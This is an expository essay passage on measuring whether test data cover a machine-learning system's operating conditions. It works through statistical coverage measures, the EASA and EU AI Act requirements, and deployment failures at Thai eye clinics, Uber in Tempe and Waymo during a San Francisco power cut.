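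Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) used a version of tag-based coverage in *What Did I Learn?* to estimate whether an automated vehicle has had enough training for a situation. They searched over 250,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing, a minimal set that they "assumed to be relevant". They label any scene with none of these patterns as unknown. Counting the unknown scenes would check that assumption with little effort, as time-based coverage does.

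Tests that cover the entire ODD might still miss conditions the vehicle meets on the road, because the manufacturer wrote the ODD. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the vehicle actually meets. They leave measuring how much of that domain an ODD covers to future research.

### Comparing the data with a target

Representativeness concerns proportions, so it requires a different comparison. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it separately for each parameter. The developer first chooses a target distribution, which is how often each value should occur. This should come from real data if available, otherwise from simulations, then from a physical argument, and from expert knowledge only as a last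 resort. The developer then checks that every bin contains data and compares each bin's share of the data with the target.

One of their two measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. It is 0 if the two match exactly. On their scale, a value below 0.05 is excellent and 0.50 or more is a failure. The van's set of 1,000 photographs scores about 0.62 with natural logarithms, so it fails despite being complete.

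They had also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA lists as an option. With so much data, it rejected even a parameter whose distribution matched the target almost perfectly. They therefore divided the chi-squared statistic by the number of samples n and took the square root, which gives a measure called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / n)

They applied both measures to old simulations of the vertical system and of a horizontal system that advises pilots to turn. The table shows five of the eight parameters.

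| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest point (vertical system) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
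| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The altitude data fill nearly 90 per cent of the bins but fail on KL divergence, because most of the encounters lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude while the target distribution extends to 2,800 feet.

However, the values of V appear to be too low. When two distributions are close, the KL divergence is about half of V². For the distance to the intruder, a divergence of 0.024 implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the reported figure. If the value for altitude is too low by the same factor, altitude fails on both measures, and the measures agree much better than they appear to in the table.

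The targets are a bigger problem. Stefani and colleagues had no representative operational data, so they set all the targets from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They concede that realistic encounters cluster at small differences in altitude, so the failure is partly due to the broad target. A developer who added data until the altitudes matched that target might make the test set less like real flying. The measure can't show whether the data or the expert is wrong.

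Checking one parameter at a time also misses how conditions combine. The van's test set could contain the right shares of fog and night, yet have no fog at night. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to the completeness check, which only establishes that a combination is present, not that it has the right share.

### Estimating the operational profile from data

For their sum over small cells of the input space, Zhao and colleagues estimate each cell's weight from data instead of asking an expert. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each recorded input and averages the bumps. For inputs with a single dimension, the estimated density at a point x is

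p(x) = (1 / nh) · Σ K( (x − Xⱼ) / h )

where X₁ to Xₙ are the recorded inputs, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. Multiplying the density at the centre of a cell by the cell's size gives the cell's weight.

The weights can greatly raise or lower the error rate. In one example, a network sorted points in a square into two classes. Its average error rate over 62,500 equal cells was 0.0030, but the weighted rate was 0.0049, because the mistakes lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. For handwritten digits, weighting reduced the error rate from 0.107 to 0.037.

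These estimates assume that the recorded inputs are a random sample of what the model meets in use. Zhao and colleagues admit that training data often aren't. But the recordings need no labels, so the van's engineer could instead use months of ordinary footage. She could also update the profile while the van is in service.

A profile is harder to estimate for pictures because each one has thousands of pixels. Zhao and colleagues used a network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, then tested only the most common cells. They suggest treating every answer in the remaining cells as wrong, which is cautious but sensible if those cells have little weight. The resulting profile is hard for an expert to check because its dimensions are the network's numbers rather than properties such as fog or blur.

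An operational profile can also help testers decide where to search for failures. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers who ignore the profile may waste their budget on failures that users rarely meet. A test of completeness instead treats rare and common combinations equally, which makes sense where rare errors do the most harm.

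### What regulators require

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", as Stefani and colleagues quote it. In their VerticalCAS paper, they interpret this as requiring every combination. The word "necessary" seems to leave room for less, and their paper on representativeness says that EASA anticipates coverage of pairs of parameters in a related objective in the same document. Covering every pair in the table of 192,000 combinations, as a covering array would, takes only 6,000 tests.

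EASA does not set thresholds for representativeness. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), it also gives developers no format or method for writing down an ODD. The agency has funded work on methods. Its *MLEAP Final Report* describes a two-year project that produced a grid for choosing between ways to check whether data are complete and representative.

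Binding rules are still pending. In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, and it planned another for 2026, as Aviación al Día reported in *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference base the work on the 2024 concept paper, so the demand for ODD coverage will probably remain in some form.

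Article 15 of the AI Act is less specific. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the article leaves measurement methods and benchmarks for the European Commission to develop with others. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

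The detail is meant to come from harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. By the time Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the expected date had been pushed back to early 2026. At that point, 25 pieces of work were in progress and 15 had been published.

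The main international series on the robustness of neural networks is ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 is an overview of methods, which CEN-CENELEC published in Europe as a technical report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. Europe had not adopted Part 2 when Tamponi and colleagues wrote.

Part 3 is about statistical methods, so it is the closest part to the tests that the van's engineer runs. It is still a draft, and the text dated 8 December (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes a warning that it may not be referred to as an International Standard. ISO lists the vote on the draft as closed, and a Serbian catalogue of ISO/IEC documents gives 28 April 2026 as the date of that stage. The published summary covers how to select, apply and manage statistical methods, but does not mention how to choose the perturbations.

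### General and sector-specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't fill this gap. Because the relevant perturbations differ so much between applications, a standard that suits every system will leave each provider to decide what to test. A provider could then choose easy perturbations and still comply. The researchers want general standards to set the principles and vocabulary, and sector-specific standards to list the perturbations, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. They also propose a public repository of methods, tests and experiences, which could be updated faster than a formal standard.

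Tamponi and colleagues discuss a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, that argues for general standards. The report favours a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Fewer documents are quicker to write and easier to maintain. The report also says the requirements should be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for providers to apply them to particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be both that general and that prescriptive. They point out that the Commission's own request allows for specifications by sector, and asks for at least a range of technical options where standards can't cover every purpose.

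Tamponi and colleagues are probably right that someone has to write lists of perturbations. A manufacturer of delivery vans should not have to work out for itself that fog matters, and an assessor can check a published list much more easily than an engineer's judgement. But they call for an exhaustive taxonomy of perturbations in each sector, and also accept that nobody can realistically identify every risk. An official list that left out glare would be worse in one respect than an engineer's list with the same gap, because every manufacturer would leave out glare and every assessor would approve.

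A general standard could reduce that danger without naming any perturbations. It could require providers to report what share of their recorded operating time fits no category on the list, and to explain what was happening during that time. This requirement would make as much sense for a hospital scanner as for a van, and the reports would give the people who maintain the sector's list a reason to change it.

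## Conditions found only in operation

Once a system is in use, its records start to show which conditions the testers left out or made too mild. The van's engineer has no such records before launch, but she can study what happened to systems other companies have already deployed.

### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. Google built a deep-learning system to check these photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that the image quality the model required conflicted with what clinics with few resources could supply.

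Google's system for diabetic retinopathy screening was trained on high-quality scans, and its makers set it to reject any photograph below a certain standard to keep it accurate. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives a range of 8 to 39 per cent for Thailand and also mentions poor lighting.

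A high accuracy figure can hide a high rate of rejected images. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients, found that the system was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. A system that is right about 95 per cent of the images it accepts gives a correct answer for 87 per cent of all images if it rejects 8 per cent of them, but for only 58 per cent if it rejects 39 per cent.

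The makers clearly expected some bad photographs, because they set a quality standard. But they seem to have misjudged how often these would occur, which is a mistake in the operational profile. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

A nurse who worked in one of these rooms could have warned them about the light. An eye specialist might not have, because specialists usually see better photographs. In a separate study that MDedge reported, 42.5 per cent of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5 per cent from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The most senior domain expert may therefore be the wrong one to ask about conditions in deployment.

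The nurses could also have mentioned the internet connection. The system had to upload every image, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. Even a complete list of image perturbations would not have included the connection.

### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains what the software did.

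The software did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian who was away from a crossing. It could still use the person's movements to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each switch it did not use her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along her lane. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

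This was partly a missing condition and partly a missing combination of conditions. The software might have handled someone who walked across the road without a bicycle, or a hard-to-identify object that stayed in its lane, so testing either condition alone could have missed the problem.

Experts could have foreseen people crossing there, and some of Uber's staff already had. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Vehicle operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from junctions, and Uber trained its operators to expect them. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also lists night-time among the lighting conditions in which Uber allowed testing. Nobody had built this knowledge into the software.

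The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the death was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than the gap in the software. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Thousands of dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

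The company had planned for dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat them as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed replies added to the congestion.

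A small increase in requests can cause a long delay. In a hypothetical example, 50 people each answer two requests a minute, so together they can handle 100. At 80 requests a minute, a car gets a quick reply. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. A tester who drove one car up to one dark signal would not see this delay.

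Waymo had therefore listed the right condition but underestimated its severity. The relevant measure was the number of cars that needed help at the same time, which no single camera image shows. An expert could have foreseen the problem, though perhaps not an expert in vision or driving. Anyone who has run a call centre knows that one event can make everyone ring at once and overwhelm the staff. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, asked what would have happened in an earthquake, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

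The company's own account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how far demand exceeded what the staff could handle.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

These cases can't show how often experts leave out a condition. The cases are well known because something went wrong, and nobody writes a report when testers list a condition correctly and the system handles it. To estimate how many conditions are still missing from the list, the van's engineer needs a log of ordinary operation.

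Suppose the vans have been on the road for a year, and the company has logged 2,000 disturbances and sorted them into types. Forty of the types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next disturbance will be of a type not yet in the log:

P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N = 40 / 2,000 = 2 per cent

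where N₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of events.

To see why this works, suppose one event is removed from the log at random. It would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999 if it is one of the 40 events whose type occurred once, so the chance is 40 in 2,000.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all disturbances, the chance that it is still unseen after N events is (1 − pᵢ)^N. The expected share of all unseen types together is

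Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N

The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives the first sum with exponent N − 1 instead of N, which makes almost no difference in a long log. The engineer doesn't need to know how many types exist or how common each one is.

If another 25 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent.

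This is the first method that gives the engineer a figure for part of u, the weight of everything her tests omit. The 2 per cent is a share of disturbances, so she still has to convert it to a share of driving. Disturbances affected 20 per cent of the driving in her original profile. If new kinds of disturbance last about as long as familiar ones, they make up about 0.4 per cent of the driving and would change her score of 0.924 by less than half a percentage point.

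The rest of u consists of conditions that are in the log but not in her tests. Glare would be one of these, and at 5 per cent of the driving it would appear in the log often enough for her to find it just by reading the list of types. She should read that list before calculating anything.

The risk can also be large even when the chance of a new type is small. The 2 per cent could be one fairly common condition or hundreds of rare ones, and the estimate doesn't measure how the classifier would perform in any of them.

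### When the estimate goes wrong

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. If the log covers only April to September, the estimated chance of meeting a new type of condition can be very low just before the first frost. The same problem arises when a company expands into another city, or when a maker of medical software logs a year of images in one well-lit clinic and then sells to ten others.

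It also assumes that events are independent. One power cut can produce thousands of entries in a day, as one did in San Francisco. If the van company added 7,000 dark signals to its log as separate events, and the number of types seen once stayed at 40, the estimate would fall from 2 per cent to 40 / 9,000, or 0.4 per cent. The log would look much more complete, though the company would have learned almost nothing about other conditions. Counting the whole power cut as one event mostly solves this problem, but somebody has to decide where one event, such as a spell of fog, ends and the next begins.

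The engineer and her colleagues also need to agree on how to sort events into types. If they group fog, rain and snow together as "bad weather", hardly any type will occur only once, and the estimate will be close to zero. If they separate fog by density, time of day and dirt on the lens, 200 types might occur once, and the estimate would be 10 per cent. Neither figure is wrong, because each is based on a different definition of a type. The best choice is probably to put two events in the same type only if the classifier is about equally accurate on both.

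Finally, the estimate covers only logged events. If the van's software fails to detect a disturbance and so never logs it, that disturbance can't affect the estimate.

### How many recordings are enough

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask how many recorded scenarios a company needs before it can stop looking for new types.

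They use the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. Here the pictures are scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a small share p, and shrink the other shares so that the total is still one.
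3. Draw scenarios at random in a computer simulation until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, that was enough in 95 or 99 per cent of the repetitions.

If the company has recorded more than S scenarios without meeting a new type, it can stop. Hauer and colleagues tried this on four lists of scenario types, three fictional and one based on real driving data. The table shows the results for two of the fictional lists.

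| Share of the imaginary type | Motorway, 45 types, 95% | Motorway, 45 types, 99% | City, 30 types, 95% | City, 30 types, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,001 | 4,594 | 46,007 | 62,250 |
| 0.0001 | 30,312 | 46,561 | 47,876 | 63,862 |
| 0.00001 | 333,595 | 512,982 | 299,600 | 458,658 |

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the simulation is hardly necessary. The chance of missing the type in S draws is (1 − p)^S, which falls to 5 per cent when S is about 3 / p. For p = 0.00001, that gives 300,000 draws, which matches the city result. A type this rare should need nearly the same number of draws on any list, but the motorway figure in the same row is about 11 per cent higher, so it may contain a small error.

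The city list needs far more data in the first row because some of its known types are very rare, with shares as low as 0.0001, and the simulation must run until those appear too.

In Hauer and colleagues' worked example, a company has 50,000 motorway scenarios, more than the 46,561 required, so they conclude with 99 per cent probability that no unseen type has a share of 0.0001 or more. Strictly, the calculation shows that if such a type existed, the company would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing it. The company would need over ten times as much data to have the same chance of seeing a type with a share of 0.00001.

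Together, a thousand rare types with a share of 0.00001 each would make up 1 per cent of all traffic. After 50,000 scenarios, about 600 of them would still be unseen and about 300 would have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate would then be 300 / 50,000, or 0.6 per cent, which is close to the true share of the unseen types. The stopping rule would also require more data, because many rare types would already be on the list, but it wouldn't estimate the share of traffic that comes from unseen types. Good-Turing is probably more useful for the van's engineer, who wants a value for u.

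Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method also needs independent samples and that p is difficult to choose in advance. They warn that a company that keeps recording in flat country is unlikely to find scenarios common in mountains.

### The same recordings with more categories

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this method to recordings from German motorways. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories, so no expert had to define them. They ran the sorting three times, each with a different number of categories, and calculated how many scenarios each version would need at 95 per cent.

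| Categories in use | Imaginary type at 0.001 | At 0.0001 | At 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

At a share of 0.001, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of the number needed with 128. Whether the same recordings count as complete therefore depends on how many categories the network sorts them into.

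Roßberg and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of categories doesn't matter, but the conflict seems smaller than that. More categories mean more rare ones, and rare known types had already raised the requirement in the fictional city list. In the last column, where the imaginary type is the rarest, the number of categories again makes almost no difference.

The figures are also not a good guide to real motorways. The researchers balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common. This helps to train the network, but the method needs the proportions found in real traffic, which the balanced data no longer have.

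Automatic sorting avoided the need for expert-defined tags, such as those of de Gelder and colleagues, but someone still had to decide what to record. The network received only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it could not create a category for fog or pedestrians.

### Turning records into tests

To know what to add, the engineer needs examples as well as an estimate of what is missing. The two main sources are detectors of unusual inputs and incident reports. A detector scores each picture by how different it is from the training pictures and saves those above a cutoff. People file incident reports when they notice that something went wrong. In both cases, a person then has to find the cause and compare it with the test space.

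| What the records show | Change to the test space | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that is not on the list | Add a perturbation | Glare, for the van |
| A listed condition beyond its strongest level | Add a severity level | Many cars that need help at dark signals at once |
| Listed conditions that occur together | Add the combination | A pedestrian who is hard to identify and is crossing away from a junction |
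| A listed condition that is more common than expected | Increase its weight | Dim retinal photographs |

The Tempe crash led to a test of this kind. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car, with Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed, according to the NTSB. Uber had switched that braking off during its own tests to avoid radar interference, but kept it on after the crash. It also changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to remember an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed.

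During the study in Thailand, the researchers changed their procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the patient automatically having to see a specialist (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey. It could also help testers, because a dim photograph is of little use as a test case until someone has worked out the correct answer, and the specialists were now doing that for many of the images that were hardest for the system.

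### What monitoring misses

A detector can only flag inputs that register as unusual. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, although it reclassified the woman several times in three seconds. A monitor that logged such changes might have exposed the weakness on one of the thousands of earlier trips. But somebody would first have had to realise that the changes mattered, which takes the same kind of foresight that the original test list needed.

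Detectors can also flag too much. The validator DAIV, for example, rejected readable digits because of noise in the background. Roßberg and colleagues used a network that also compresses and rebuilds its inputs, though to form categories rather than to raise alarms. Its average error was about 11 times as large on held-out scenarios from the same dataset as on its training scenarios. A cutoff based on the training scenarios would probably flag a lot of ordinary traffic, and the engineer would soon stop looking at the alerts.

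False alarms can affect safety directly. Uber's software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency, because the company worried about braking for hazards that did not exist. That delay took up most of the time left before the crash in Tempe.

People also miss things. Uber required its operators to report unusual events on a tablet in the car, but an operator who is watching a video will miss many of them. Even attentive staff may not report something they see every week. Incident reports can therefore cover the most ordinary conditions least well, which may have happened with the hospital errors that never reached the reporting system.

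The engineer can cover part of this gap by having someone label a random sample of the pictures that the detector did not flag. If glare makes up 5 per cent of the driving and the detector never flags it, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 pictures with glare, enough to notice that the classifier gets most of them wrong. The sample would be much less useful for a condition that makes up 0.1 per cent of the driving, since there is about a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 pictures would show it. A random sample also gives her fair weights for the operational profile, which a collection of flagged pictures can't provide.

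She also has to decide how broadly to describe each new condition. In response to the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about regional outages, refined the confirmation procedure to match the size of its fleet, and revised its emergency plans. If a tester adds only "power cut" to the list, the next test will check whether the cars know about power cuts. Koopman's earthquake could block roads and overwhelm the same staff while the traffic signals stayed on. The condition "many vehicles need help at once" would cover both, and the van company could test it by sending its staff a few hundred simulated requests in ten minutes.
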